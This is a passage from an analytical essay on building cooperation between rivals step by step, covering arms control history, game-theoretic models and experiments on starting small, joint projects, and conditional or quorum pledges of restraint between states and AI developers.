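These cases are famous partly because they produced results, though in one case the result was a fraud. A fair test would also count the invitations that failed. Sokov and Potter describe two later attempts to repeat 1991. In November 2001 President George W. Bush offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement. Vladimir Putin was willing to match him but wanted a treaty, and they settled on a very short one. In January 2013 President Barack Obama proposed cutting the New START limit by about a third through a joint declaration. Moscow refused to discuss it without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

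More recent offers have done no better. The Biden administration pledged not to carry out destructive tests of one type of anti-satellite missile. Bunn reports that scores of countries joined, but that Russia and China had not as of June 2023. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. Kristensen and colleagues report that the United States rejected the offer, although Russia has indicated it will keep to the limits for now.

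Even with the failures included, we cannot observe what would have happened if Kennedy had given a different speech in 1963. Fear after a crisis, economic decline and the collapse of a state could each have produced restraint without any reciprocity, and there are too few cases to separate their effects. The United States and the Soviet Union were also unusual rivals, because each could still destroy the other after being cheated.

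Undetected cheating also biases the count. If Pasechnik had stayed at his institute and Yeltsin had kept silent, historians might still describe Nixon's renunciation as the most complete success of the period.

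## Starting small and raising the stakes

In the arms control cases, governments mostly chose steps that gave up only what they could spare. Economists have studied how large the first step should be, and how fast later ones should grow, when two parties can divide what is at stake between them into installments. They usually advise starting small.

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) points out that the advice to start small has a weakness, because a stranger can behave well while little is at stake in order to cheat later.

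### An example in two steps

Suppose a leader is 60 percent sure that its follower is trustworthy. Restraint comes in two steps, the first at stakes s (between 0 and 1) and the second at full stakes of 1. In each step, the follower sees the leader's choice before making its own. Payoffs are those of the base example multiplied by the stakes. At the first step, a leader that shows restraint therefore gains s if the follower does the same and loses 3s if the follower races. An opportunist gets s by returning the restraint and 2s by racing. A trustworthy follower always returns restraint, so a follower that races must be an opportunist, and the leader will not trust it again.

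The leader needs to be 75 percent confident that the other side is not an opportunist before it risks full stakes, and it is still below that level. If the other side reciprocates at the first step, the leader's confidence can reach 75 percent, but only if enough opportunists fail to reciprocate.

Of 100 such followers, 60 are trustworthy, and all of them answer. For these 60 to make up three-quarters of the followers who answer, the total must be 80, so 20 of the 40 opportunists can answer and the other 20 must betray the leader by racing at the first step.

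Opportunists' own interests push the share who race toward half. If fewer than half raced, an answer to the first step would leave the leader less than 75 percent sure, and the leader would refuse to take the second. Opportunists who had waited for that second step would have done better to race. If more than half raced, the leader would always take the second step, and a patient opportunist would do better by waiting. Only when exactly half race would neither group do better by switching.

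The leader then gets an answer 80 percent of the time, so its first step is worth 0.8 × s − 0.2 × 3s = 0.2s on average. The second step adds nothing on average, because at exactly 75 percent the leader only breaks even by holding back. With no second step to wait for, all 40 opportunists would have raced, and the leader would have lost 0.6s on average from the same first step.

The opportunist's calculation determines how often the leader holds back again at the second step. Let d be the weight an opportunist gives to a second-step payoff relative to a first-step one, so a fully patient opportunist has a d of 1. Racing at once brings it 2s. Waiting brings it s now and, if the leader holds back again, 2 at the second step, which is worth 2d today. If the leader holds back again with probability q, the two plans are equally good when 2s = s + 2dq, so q = s/(2d).

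With s at 0.2 and a fully patient opportunist, q is 0.1, so the leader goes on to full restraint only one time in ten after a small first step that goes well. If it did so more often, every opportunist would wait, and the leader would learn nothing from an answer to the first step. Two steps at full stakes work better in this case. The leader's expected gain rises from 0.04 to 0.2, and it goes on half the time after an answer.

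### When a small first step helps

In this example, the leader comes out ahead if it gets an answer at least 75 percent of the time, whatever the size s of the first step. At a starting belief of p, it gets an answer with probability p/0.75, so it should begin if p is above 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. A third step lowers the threshold to 0.42, and eight steps lower it to about 0.10. Cooperation can begin at these low beliefs because the prospect of later steps gives opportunists a reason to behave well in the early ones.

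A small first step limits the damage from a single betrayal. A leader that starts at full stakes faces a 20 percent chance of losing 3 at once. If it could not recover from that loss, it has good reason to start at stakes of 0.2 and accept a smaller average gain.

Starting small is worth much more when opportunists are impatient. If s is greater than 2d, an opportunist does better by racing at once, even if it knows that the leader would trust it at the second step. Suppose d is 0.1 and s is 0.25. Racing brings the opportunist 0.5, while waiting brings it 0.25 now and the equivalent of 0.2 later, so every opportunist races. The leader loses 0.15 on average at the first step, but it then knows whom it can trust and gains 0.6 at the second, for a net gain of 0.45. If the first step were at full stakes, the leader would lose 0.6 on it and have a net gain of zero. The best first step here is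 the smallest one at which opportunists still race.

In Kydd's two-round model, a first round of the right size could expose even a patient opportunist, which was easier because both sides chose at the same time. An opportunist that held back gave up 1.8 times the stakes, partly because it risked being exploited. A follower that has already seen the leader hold back runs no such risk and gives up only the difference between 2s and s. Letting the follower see the first move reduces fear, as the experiments on leadership showed, but it also makes it easier for an opportunist to pretend to be trustworthy.

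If opportunists are impatient and there are enough steps, cooperation can begin from almost any belief about the follower. Suppose a leader thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that its follower is trustworthy, and d is again 0.1. The leader sets stakes of 0.01, 0.04, 0.16, 0.64 and 1. An opportunist gets 0.02 by racing at the first step and the equivalent of 0.018 by waiting for the second, so it races at once. On average, the leader loses about 0.03 at the first step and gains about 0.09 from the remaining four. Testing a follower that is almost certainly an opportunist is therefore worthwhile, because the first stake is so small.

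In *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), the economist Joel Watson modeled a long-term partnership in which each side is unsure whether the other is a good or bad type. The partners set the stakes together, but each decides alone whether to cooperate or betray. Watson proved that in the most efficient outcomes, the partners generally start with small stakes and raise them over time, and good and bad types separate quickly. Two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first.

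### The patient opportunist

An opportunist that can wait is much harder to expose. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust another person without knowing that person's motives. That person can show reliability only through actions, such as repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful services. Building a reputation is therefore worthwhile in the model, which explains why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. The model also identifies when someone benefits from exploiting their reputation, and until then an enemy has a reason to act like a friend.

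Such an enemy still benefits the leader while it waits. In the base example, an opportunist that answers three steps at stakes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 gives the leader a gain of 0.7. But at the fourth step, a leader that has learned nothing from those answers risks 2.4.

To avoid this, the leader has to make waiting unattractive. An opportunist facing stakes of s now and a larger amount s′ at the next step gets 2s by racing now. If it waits one step and then races, it gets the equivalent of s + 2ds′. Waiting is better if s′ is more than s/(2d). If d is 0.1, stakes can grow up to fivefold at each step without giving opportunists a reason to wait. If d is 0.25, they can double, and if d is 0.4, they can grow by a quarter. If d is above 0.5, the stakes would have to fall.

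Suppose d is 0.4 and the leader starts at 0.1. If it doubles the stakes each time until they reach 1, it needs only four increases. But opportunists will wait to race until the stakes are at least 0.8. A leader that kept to the schedule would gain 0.7 from the first three steps and then lose 2.4. If it instead raised the stakes by slightly less than a quarter each time, it would need eleven increases to reach full stakes, but opportunists would race at the first step and the leader would lose only 0.3.

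Longer gaps between steps also help, because d measures patience per step. An opportunist that values a payoff 10 percent less for each month of delay has a d of 0.9 if the steps come monthly, and no rising schedule will expose it. If the steps come yearly, its d is about 0.28, and the stakes can grow by up to 77 percent per step and still expose it. Starting at 0.1, the leader would still need five years to reach full stakes.

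A patient opportunist may never cheat in an open-ended relationship. If restraint at full stakes continues indefinitely, an opportunist that keeps reciprocating gets 1 at every step. For any d above 0.5, this is worth more to it than getting 2 once and then nothing. It becomes dangerous when it can foresee a last step, or a prize so large that it would no longer need the relationship.

### Keeping to a slow schedule

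A slow schedule is also hard to stick to. If every opportunist races at the first step, any follower that answers must be trustworthy, and both it and the leader would then like to skip the next ten steps and go straight to full stakes. But opportunists can foresee this. With a d of 0.4, answering a first step of 0.1 and then racing at full stakes would bring an opportunist the equivalent of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for racing at once. Opportunists would therefore all answer, and the first step would no longer distinguish them from trustworthy followers.

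So the leader has to bind itself to a pace that will look needlessly slow once things are going well. Watson's two papers on starting small differ on whether partners can bind themselves this way. The quick separation in *Starting Small and Commitment* depends on partners being able to stick to their original plan. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) instead required the plan to survive a strong test of whether the partners would want to change it as they learned about each other. Starting small was the only equilibrium that passed. According to Watson's later paper, though, partners who can rewrite their agreement take longer to learn whether they can trust each other than partners who can commit to a plan.

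Governments and companies change plans under political and commercial pressure. People on both sides who wanted the benefits of full cooperation sooner would press their leaders to speed up. A published schedule might help a leader resist them, and Osgood's rule of keeping to announced dates could also help by stopping the initiator from moving too early.

### Strangers and trial orders

Low initial stakes can also deter cheating by people who could otherwise leave and start again. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson's *Building rational cooperation on their own* describes a 1996 model by Parikshit Ghosh and Debraj Ray as one in which communities try to cooperate with limited information about members' past behavior. Someone there who cheats and loses a partner can find a new one who doesn't know about the cheating.

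Under the base payoffs, if new partnerships began at full stakes, an opportunist could get 2 in every round by cheating one stranger after another. Starting small can remove this advantage. Suppose each new partnership begins with two rounds at a tenth of full stakes. A cheat has to repeat these rounds with every new partner, so it gets 0.1, 0.1 and then 2, or 2.2 over three rounds. It would get 3 by staying with an established partner and reciprocating. One trial round would not be enough, because a cheat would then get 2.1 over two rounds, compared with 2 for reciprocating.

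Two newcomers who trusted each other would prefer to skip the trial. They have reason to accept it only if some people in the community would cheat anyway, because then neither can be sure that the other won't. Rival states and leading AI companies are too few and too well known to each other for this kind of deterrence to matter much. A government that breaks an agreement cannot easily find another superpower that doesn't know about it.

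Firms buying from suppliers abroad fit the model more closely. Andreoni and colleagues cite evidence from James Rauch and Joel Watson (2003) that starting small helps build commercial relationships in developing countries. A foreign buyer may begin with a small order for a simple product because it doesn't know whether the supplier can meet its price, quality and delivery requirements. If the goods are satisfactory, it may place a large order or help pay for a modern factory. The case for a trial is stronger when the large project is riskier and when another supplier would be hard to find.

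The trial order mostly tests ability, which is easier to test than intention because a factory that can't sew a straight seam can't hide this by waiting for a larger order. The buyer also learns more if the trial product resembles the one it wants in the end, which is a further reason to doubt that concessions on trade or culture are good evidence of how a state will act on arms. A buyer that can inspect the supplier's work in progress has less need to start small.

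### Rising stakes in a group stag hunt

Starting small should work best when fear is the only obstacle, because no opportunist is then waiting for higher stakes. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a version of the weak-link game in which each player chose whether to contribute, and a group project succeeded only if everyone did. The experiment, which Nikolov (2015) registered under the same title, had 256 participants at Renmin University in Beijing.

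Some groups played for high stakes throughout, some played for low stakes in the first half and high stakes in the second, and the rest played for gradually rising stakes. According to *Groups work better when stakes are gradually increased* (2019), a summary from Binghamton University, the gradual groups coordinated successfully nearly two-thirds of the time, two to four times as often as the other groups.

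The most informative comparison is with the groups whose stakes jumped. They had also started small, so low initial stakes were evidently not enough. Ye and colleagues explain the results with a model in which players learn from each round what to expect of the others. A player who has seen everyone contribute a little has good reason to expect slightly more from them, but less reason to expect several times as much. Ye and colleagues recommend gradual increases mainly for groups that cannot talk to each other or that get little information about one another.

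*Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which players contributed to a shared good in real time and could make small commitments at their own pace. The reasoning was that people are willing to contribute if they believe others are contributing at similar levels, and that small commitments keep anyone from getting far ahead of the rest and being exploited.

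### Rising stakes with opportunists

A prisoner's dilemma is a harder test, because a player who wants only money will defect in the last round. Andreoni and Samuelson built their model around the observation that many people cooperate anyway. They assumed that some players always prefer to cooperate, some always prefer to defect, and the rest prefer to cooperate if the chance that the other player will do the same is above their personal threshold.

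Their game has two rounds and a fixed total at stake, which the experimenter can divide between the rounds. They proved, under some technical assumptions about how players' thresholds are distributed, that moving stakes to the second round increases cooperation in the first. But once the second round is large enough, more and more players who cooperated in the first round defect in the second. In one of their examples, total earnings rose until two-thirds of the stakes were in the second round, and eventually fell.

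To test this, they had 110 undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin play 20 of these two-round games each, never with the same partner twice. In each round a player could take x points or give the partner 3x. The values of x in the two rounds added up to 10, and the computer chose the split at random. The table shows some of the results.

| Share of stakes in second round | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in second round | Average joint earnings (points) |
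|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 |
| 30% | 16% | 22% | 27.1 |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 |
| 70% | 67% | 13% | 31.6 |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 |

Joint earnings could range from 20 to 60 points. They were highest when 60 percent of the stakes were in the second round, 35 percent above the 24.2 points earned when all the stakes were there. A curve fitted to all the results peaked at a second-round share of 65 percent. Andreoni and Samuelson concluded that the second round should be one and a half to two times as large as the first.

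Most of that improvement, though, came from having something at stake in both rounds. Pairs with equal stakes in both rounds already earned 31.2 points, so starting small added less than 5 percent. This fits the two-step example, where the first step was worth taking because a later one followed, not because it was small.

Many players in these data acted as patient opportunists, cooperating in the first round and defecting in the second. Of the 894 games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 began with both players cooperating. In the second round, both cooperated again in only 26 of those 232 games, and both defected in 127. Players also did not become more trusting with experience. They cooperated in 34 percent of all their decisions but in only 26 percent during the last ten games.

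Players also cooperated more when little was at stake, even if they had nothing to gain from a good reputation. When only a tenth of the stakes was left for the second round, 38 percent cooperated in it, more than twice the share in the first round. Some good behaviour at low stakes may therefore occur simply because it requires little sacrifice.

Other experiments give somewhat more support to starting small. Andreoni and Samuelson cite work by Ken Binmore and colleagues in which players trusted a randomly chosen opponent more readily when the stakes started low and rose than when the high stakes came first.

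### Do people choose to start small?

In all of these experiments with fixed schedules, the players did not have to agree on a pace because it was set for them. Andreoni and colleagues repeated the two-round game but let the players propose how to divide the stakes. Before each game, both players submitted a proposal, and the computer picked one at random without telling them whose it was. In two sessions, 44 people played 20 games each with changing partners.

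At first, most players did the opposite of what the theory recommends. In the first six games, 61 percent usually proposed a larger first round and 36 percent a smaller one. By the last six, 54 percent proposed starting small and 36 percent still proposed starting large. In a separate session of 40 games with 22 players, the share who started small rose from 45 to 64 percent. A substantial minority never learned to start small, and those who did learn needed many games with new partners, which rivals with only one relationship to get right don't have.

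Putting 60 percent of the stakes in the second round again worked best. Over the last ten games, pairs earned about 10 percent more than pairs in the original experiment, and about 19 percent more when the stakes were fairly evenly divided. Andreoni and colleagues suspect that a partner can learn something about a person who makes a sensible proposal. In theory the partner may learn nothing, because there is an equilibrium in which opportunists and cooperators all propose the same stakes.

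They looked for this effect in cases where a player proposed a fairly even division and the computer used a different one that was also fairly even, so the player could infer that the partner had similar ideas. In the last ten games, these players were noticeably more likely to cooperate in the first round, but over all 20 games the effect was close to zero. People who propose even divisions may also be more cooperative to begin with. If the effect is real, a rival's proposal for a schedule is worth studying before anyone has taken a step, though an opportunist who knew this could copy the proposal without giving anything up.

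### When gradualism does harm

Small steps can also leave both sides worse off than a simple choice between full trust and none. *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) compared the two. A sender in a relationship with no fixed end chooses among several levels of trust without knowing whether the receiver is trustworthy, according to VCEE's *New working paper*, an announcement of an earlier version. The model predicts that senders will gradually raise their trust in receivers who reciprocate, and the experiments provided strong evidence that they do.

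The 2020 version, *Building Trust*, reports experiments that varied how uncertain senders were about receivers and how much trusting could earn. Compared with an all-or-nothing game, gradualism raised joint payoffs in some conditions and lowered them in others. People readily used small steps, even when they would have been better off without them.

The base example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the leader is already 80 percent sure of its follower, and there are two steps. If the opportunists are patient, everyone answers at the first step. Two steps at full stakes are then worth 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to the leader, while starting at a tenth is worth only 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the opportunists are so impatient that they race at once under either plan, the full-stakes plan is worth 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 and the small start is worth 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82. The trustworthy follower also loses from the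 delay, since it gets only a tenth of what it could have had from the first step.

A leader may waste time on unnecessary tests if it underestimates how much it already trusts its rival. If it overestimates how quickly opportunists lose patience, it may raise the stakes too fast and be betrayed when they are highest. It has to judge both before it begins, and it will learn little about opportunists' patience from the steps themselves until an opportunist has raced.

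## Joint projects built by successive contributions

Small steps can also build a joint project, as when two neighbours dig a ditch in stages. Economists who study such projects usually assume that each side knows what the other wants. This assumption removes the doubts about the other side's character that motivate most advice to start small, but each side would still rather let the other contribute.

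Thomas Schelling, an American economist who applied bargaining theory to nuclear strategy, made an early case for paying in parts. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), he imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other is tempted to keep its money, and the fear of this can prevent any agreement. If they split the gifts into 100 installments of $10,000, neither risks more than $10,000 at a time, and each can stop as soon as the other does.

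The last installment is a weak point because no later payment depends on it. A party that cares only about the other's gift will keep its final $10,000. If the other party foresees this, it has no reason to make its own last payment. The same reasoning then applies to the payment before, and so on back to the first. Later papers on joint projects model what could make the last payment worthwhile.

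### A project that costs 10

Another of Schelling's examples is a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two homeowners. Neither would dig it alone and lose $200, but if they split the bill, each gains $300. Schelling expected neighbours to manage this. He was less sure about a job that only one person can do, such as running a scout troop, which takes 10 hours a week and is worth 8 hours to each neighbour. One of them has to do all the work, and the other has to find some way to make up for it.

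Suppose the homeowners have no contract and pay in installments that they cannot recover. The ditch is useless until it is finished. Once they have paid slightly more than 2 in total, either of them would rather pay the rest than lose the ditch. The first homeowner might therefore hope to pay a little over 2 and leave the rest to the second. But the second knows that the first would also rather pay the rest, so the second can wait too.

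*Joint Projects without Commitment* (Admati and Perry, 1991) analyses this kind of standoff. Two partners take turns contributing until the project is complete, and neither can get their money back. If both look ahead, only one course of play is possible, and it can leave the project unfinished even though the partners together would gain from completing it.

The ditch example shows why. Suppose the homeowners take monthly turns, and each values a payoff 10 percent less for every month it is delayed. Suppose also that one large payment costs very slightly more than several small ones, so a homeowner who is otherwise indifferent prefers to share the bill.

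The reasoning starts with the last contribution. A homeowner who finishes the ditch for 0.8 gets 8 − 0.8 = 7.2. Waiting a month for the other homeowner to finish it is also worth 7.2, so 0.8 is the most either will pay to finish it.

The homeowner who makes the second-to-last payment gets the finished ditch a month later, which is worth 7.2 today. If that homeowner skips the turn, the other makes this payment next month, and the one who skipped pays the final 0.8 and gets the ditch the month after. Skipping is worth about 5.83 today, so the second-to-last payment can be at most the difference, about 1.37. The payment before it can be at most 1.11, and the one before that 0.90. Each limit is 19 percent lower than the one that follows it.

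The payments never add up to more than 8, however many there are. The homeowners would take six payments to finish a ditch that cost 5, but they would never start one that cost 10. In this example, two people who both want the ditch will dig it only if one of them would have paid for it alone.

Admati and Perry contrast this with a subscription game, in which partners pay only if their pledges cover the full cost. The outcome is then efficient. Each homeowner can pledge 5 and lose nothing if the other refuses.

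A less complete promise can also be enough. In *Joint Projects with Commitments to the Final Step*, Samejima (2020) lets a partner promise in advance to make the last payment once that payment would complete the project. Suppose one homeowner promises the final 2.8. The other can then pay 7.2 now and break even, because a ditch finished next month is worth 7.2 today. The other gains nothing by waiting for the first homeowner to pay the 7.2 as well, since the first would then pay 10 for something worth 8. The ditch gets finished, and the homeowner who made the promise gains 5.2. Samejima points out that the promise benefits the side that makes it, even though it looks generous.

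### A bonus for finishing

In 2000 the economists Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews studied a different game, in which everyone contributes at the same time in each round and even an unfinished project can be worth something. According to *Giving Little by Little* (Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund, 2007), Marx and Matthews showed that several rounds can achieve what a single round cannot, but only if the payoff jumps when the project is complete.

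Suppose even a partly dug ditch drains some water. Each unit of money spent on it is worth 0.7 to each homeowner, and finishing it adds a bonus of 1 each, so the complete ditch is still worth 8 to each. A homeowner loses 0.3 on each unit they pay, so paying is worthwhile only if it helps to win the bonus. In the last round, a homeowner can pay up to about 3.3 units to finish the ditch before the loss exceeds the bonus.

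A single round therefore fails, because at least one homeowner would have to pay 5 or more. Two rounds can succeed if each pays 2 in the first and 3 in the second. In the second round, a homeowner who holds back the 3 avoids a loss of 0.9 but gives up the bonus of 1, so both pay.

A homeowner who holds back the 2 in the first round avoids a loss of 0.6. But 8 units are then left to pay, so at least one homeowner would have to pay 4 or more in the second round, which is more than the bonus justifies. The project stops, and the homeowner who held back loses the 2.2 that the second round would have brought.

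If there is no bonus and each unit is instead worth 0.8 to each homeowner, the finished ditch is still worth 8 to each of them. But a homeowner now loses 0.2 on every unit paid in the last round, so nobody pays in that round. The homeowners then have no reason to pay in the first round either.

Paying together does not guarantee success, even with the bonus. If each homeowner expects the other to pay nothing, neither pays, as in a stag hunt. The installments make it possible to finish the ditch, but each homeowner still has to expect the other to pay.

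### Small contributions in the laboratory

Duffy and colleagues tested these ideas by comparing games with one round of contributions to games with several. People contributed more when they had several rounds, as the work of Schelling and of Marx and Matthews suggests. But the increase did not seem to depend on a bonus for finishing, or on whether players could respond to what others in their group had done.

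The second result does not fit Schelling's explanation well. Players who cannot respond to each other cannot reward a contribution or stop when a partner stops, so something other than growing trust must have raised their contributions. There was a similar hint in the slower version of Pilisuk's disarmament game, where players also made their small moves without feedback. Perhaps people find it easier to give a little several times than a lot at once. That would still help a step-by-step scheme begin, but it gives little reason to think the steps themselves build trust.

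Choi, Gale and Kariv (2008), in *Sequential equilibrium in monotone games*, studied games in which players choose at the same time and can never reduce what they have committed. Such games have so many equilibria that theory alone predicts little. Choi and colleagues therefore focused on equilibria in which all players follow the same strategy and respond only to the current state of the game. Several main features of this narrower kind of equilibrium appeared in the data. A model that also allowed for mistakes, with mistakes less common when they reduced a player's payoff more, came close to matching people's actual choices. At least in these games, simple responses to the group's progress explained much of what people did.

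### When either side can walk away

A partner may also leave before a project is finished and keep what the other has already given. *Gradualism in Bargaining and Contribution Games* (Compte and Jehiel, 2004) shows that this possibility alone forces concessions to be gradual. In its model, each concession makes leaving more attractive to the other side, although a negotiated agreement would still be better for the two sides overall.

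Suppose two parties are dividing 100. Each begins by claiming all of it, and both expect to settle at 50. Either can end the talks and call an arbitrator, who splits the difference between their latest positions. Arbitration leaves each of them 10 worse off than that split.

If the first party immediately offers 50 while the second still claims 100, the arbitrator would award the second 75. The second would keep 65 after the loss of 10, so it would walk out. The first party can safely offer at most 20, because the arbitrator would then award the second 60, leaving it with 50, no more than it expects from settling. The second can then offer 40 in return, and the first can move to 50.

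The less the parties would lose from arbitration, the more slowly they have to approach an agreement, even if both want one. If each party lost only 2, the first offer could not exceed 4, and they would need 13 offers to reach the same settlement.

In a joint project, a party that stops contributing can still use what has already been built. In the ditch example with a bonus of 1 for finishing, if one homeowner pays a full share of 5 first, the other immediately gets drainage worth 3.5. Finishing the ditch would bring the second homeowner another 4.5 but would require a payment of 5, so the second homeowner doesn't pay. A government that made all its concessions at once could likewise leave its rival content with a half-finished agreement.

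### Cooperation that cannot be reduced

A side that cannot take back its cooperation also loses a way to punish cheating. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) studies two players who each choose a level of cooperation and can raise it later but never lower it. They do best by raising their levels gradually. If payoffs change smoothly with the level, cooperation stops short of the efficient level, however patient the players are.

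Suppose a side that cooperates at level x gives the other side x every month and loses x²/2 itself. The first small increases in x then add little to its loss, and later ones add more. The two sides do best when both cooperate at level 1, where each gains 0.5 a month. As before, a month's delay reduces the value of a payoff by 10 percent.

If the sides can reverse their cooperation, both can go to level 1 at once. A cheat would gain 1 in the first month and nothing after that, because the other side would stop cooperating. Honest cooperation is worth 0.5 every month, or 5 in total.

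If the sides cannot reverse an increase, a side that cheats by staying at zero while the other goes to 1 collects 1 every month from then on, and the other side can only refuse to go higher. The sides therefore have to start lower and hold back some increases, so that a side that cheats has something to lose. In this example, the fastest rise that gives neither side a reason to cheat begins at 0.45, continues to 0.56, 0.63, 0.67 and 0.70, and approaches 0.9 without ever reaching it.

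The ceiling exists because players make each increase only if the promise of the next one justifies it. After the first increase, from 0 to 0.45, the next has to be about a quarter as large. Close to 0.9, each increase has to be almost as large as the one before, and above 0.9 it would have to be larger, so the rise could never end. Players who discounted a month's delay by only 1 percent could approach 0.99, but still not 1.

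In this example the gap at the top hardly matters, since each side gains 0.495 a month at level 0.9. The slow start matters more, because each side gains only about 0.35 in the first month. If the steps came yearly instead of monthly, the sides would spend years well below the level they wanted.

Irreversible investment can have the opposite effect when it ties a side to its partner. Chisik (1998) uses this effect to explain why many trade agreements lower tariffs gradually. As firms specialize and build capacity to serve one trading partner, their country has more to lose from a trade war. Each side can still raise its tariffs, but doing so does it more harm, which makes lower tariffs possible later. The victim of cheating can still retaliate because only the investment is permanent, whereas in Lockwood and Thomas's model the concession itself is permanent, which protects the cheat.

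### Contributions that others can take out

Preventing parties from withdrawing their contributions has a further advantage if several of them share what they have built. *The Free Rider Problem*, by Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, compares two versions of a model in which people divide their income between private spending and a lasting public good. People can take resources back out of the public good in the reversible version but not in the irreversible one, where the good shrinks only through wear and tear.

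In the reversible version, the public good can settle at a range of levels, and adding more people raises the highest and lowers the lowest. In the irreversible version, the range narrows to a single level as wear and tear becomes negligible. *Dynamic Free Riding with Irreversible Investments* (2014), by the same three economists, adds that the highest level approaches the efficient one as people become very patient.

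Whether contributors to a joint project can make withdrawals matters partly because one may spend what another put in. For example, if three households share a fund and any of them can take money out, 100 added by one household may end up paying for another's holiday. A ban on withdrawals keeps the 100 in the fund, although the other households may respond by contributing less.

Battaglini and colleagues tested both versions in the laboratory. In *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem* (2016), they report that the public good settled at a lower level when people could withdraw from it, as the theory predicted. Both groups built it up too slowly and ended with too little, though still more than the theory predicted.

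That theory considers only strategies in which people respond to the current size of the public good, not to who contributed, so nobody withholds a contribution to punish a particular person. Lockwood and Thomas allow such punishment, which is why irreversibility can hurt in their model and help in this one. Whether a permanent contribution is wise therefore depends on whether the greater danger is that a partner will take it or that the contributor will be unable to respond to cheating.

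### Permanent contributions and permanent breaches

A contribution that its maker cannot withdraw reassures the partner, but the risk of a breach that nobody can undo makes each side warier of contributing. In the base example divided into ten steps, one step gains 0.1 if the rival answers it and loses 0.3 if the rival races. Suppose these are monthly amounts. If the initiator can repair the damage after a month, it needs to be 75 percent sure of an answer. If the damage is permanent, it loses 0.3 every month, which adds up to 3 at a 10 percent monthly discount. It then needs to be about 97 percent sure to risk that loss for a gain of 0.1.

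A step that looks like a tenth of full restraint can therefore put as much at risk as full restraint did in the original example. Dividing restraint into steps limits the danger only if the harm from a breach shrinks as the steps get smaller.

Schelling's advice on threats suggests a partial remedy: penalize the approach to a breach as well as the breach itself. In his example, a man who wants to kick a dog faces a modest punishment for each step he takes toward it. The steps themselves do no harm, but punishing each one makes the next penalty more believable while the man can still turn back. This works only if outsiders can see and recognize the preparations for a breach. Schelling also warned that the side under threat can advance in small steps that each seem too minor to justify a large response.

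Holding back is often less reassuring than paying for part of the ditch, because it doesn't reduce what both sides still have to do. If a country refrains from nuclear tests for a month, its rival is safer for that month, but both must hold back just as much the next month. The Soviet Union, for instance, was free to resume testing after its long halt in the 1980s. Past restraint can even make a breach more tempting, because a rival that has made no progress for a year is easier to overtake.

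Abstention is more like a contribution when it destroys the means of doing the forbidden thing. Schelling suggested that two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make it useless. Similarly, a government that dismantles a warhead gives its rival something more lasting than one that moves the warhead to a bunker. But a side that destroys its means of racing can no longer threaten to use them if the rival cheats, so it has the same reason to proceed gradually as Lockwood and Thomas's players.

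Temporary restraint can also contribute to a joint project if the sides use the time to build something that lasts. The Soviet test halt, for example, set a precedent for foreign monitoring. An AI pause would contribute in the same way if safety research done during it still protected both sides after development resumed.

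## Conditional commitments

In the subscription game from the last section, neither homeowner pays anything unless the pledges cover the full cost of the ditch. Rival AI developers could make similar pledges of restraint that take effect only if a specified event occurs or a specified party does its share.

In the base example, an actor that holds back unconditionally must be 75 percent sure that its rival will do the same. An actor that pledges to hold back only if its rival does can still gain 1 from mutual restraint. If the rival races, the actor races too and gets 0, so it can make the pledge however little it trusts the rival.

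A conditional commitment works only if both sides agree on what counts as meeting the condition and the pledger can see whether the rival has met it. The pledger also needs a reason to keep its word once the rival has done so. An opportunist complies only if the penalty for a breach outweighs what it would gain by racing.

A conditional pledge can be worth making even if the pledger sometimes misjudges what its rival is doing. Suppose the pledger always recognizes restraint but sometimes mistakes racing for restraint, and so holds back alone. If it thinks the rival is 60 percent likely to hold back, the pledge is worth making as long as the pledger detects more than half of all racing. If it thinks the chance is only 20 percent, it has to detect more than 11 cases in 12.

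### Unilateral, matching and quorum pledges

A unilateral pledge binds the party that makes it regardless of what rivals do, though it may still depend on another condition, such as the result of a safety test. A matching pledge ties one side's restraint to how much restraint the other side shows. A quorum pledge takes effect once enough parties have signed it.

Matching pledges can fail to produce any restraint. Suppose company A promises to pause training once company B has paused, and B promises to pause once A has. Neither pauses, because each is waiting for the other, and neither has broken its promise.

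A quorum pledge with a fixed start date avoids this circle because each company's commitment depends on the other's signature instead of its pause. Each company promises to pause on 1 March if both have signed by 1 February. Signing first is safe because a company doesn't have to pause if its rival refuses to sign. Once both have signed, each must pause on the same day without waiting for the other. Either could still break its promise, so the pledge needs a penalty for a breach.

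A small unconditional promise can also keep two conditional promises from depending entirely on each other. Suppose each company promises to pause for one month, plus half a month for every month that the other pauses. Both must then pause for two months. If one does nothing, the other must pause for only one month. Without the guaranteed month, both promises would be satisfied only if neither company paused.

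Quorums are most useful when there are several rivals. In an earlier example, a leader raced because it doubted that all three of its rivals would follow if it held back. It could safely have signed a pledge that took effect only once all four had signed, provided that signatories kept their word.

Choosing the size of the quorum is harder. If five companies are each 90 percent likely to sign, a quorum of five is met 59 percent of the time and a quorum of four 92 percent. But a quorum of four lets one company stay out and race, and each may hope to be that company. Requiring all five signatures prevents this, because any refusal cancels the pledge, but it also gives every company a veto.

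### Pledges that depend on a model's capabilities

Most pledges that AI companies have published depend on what their own models can do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes their general form. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay deployment or development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

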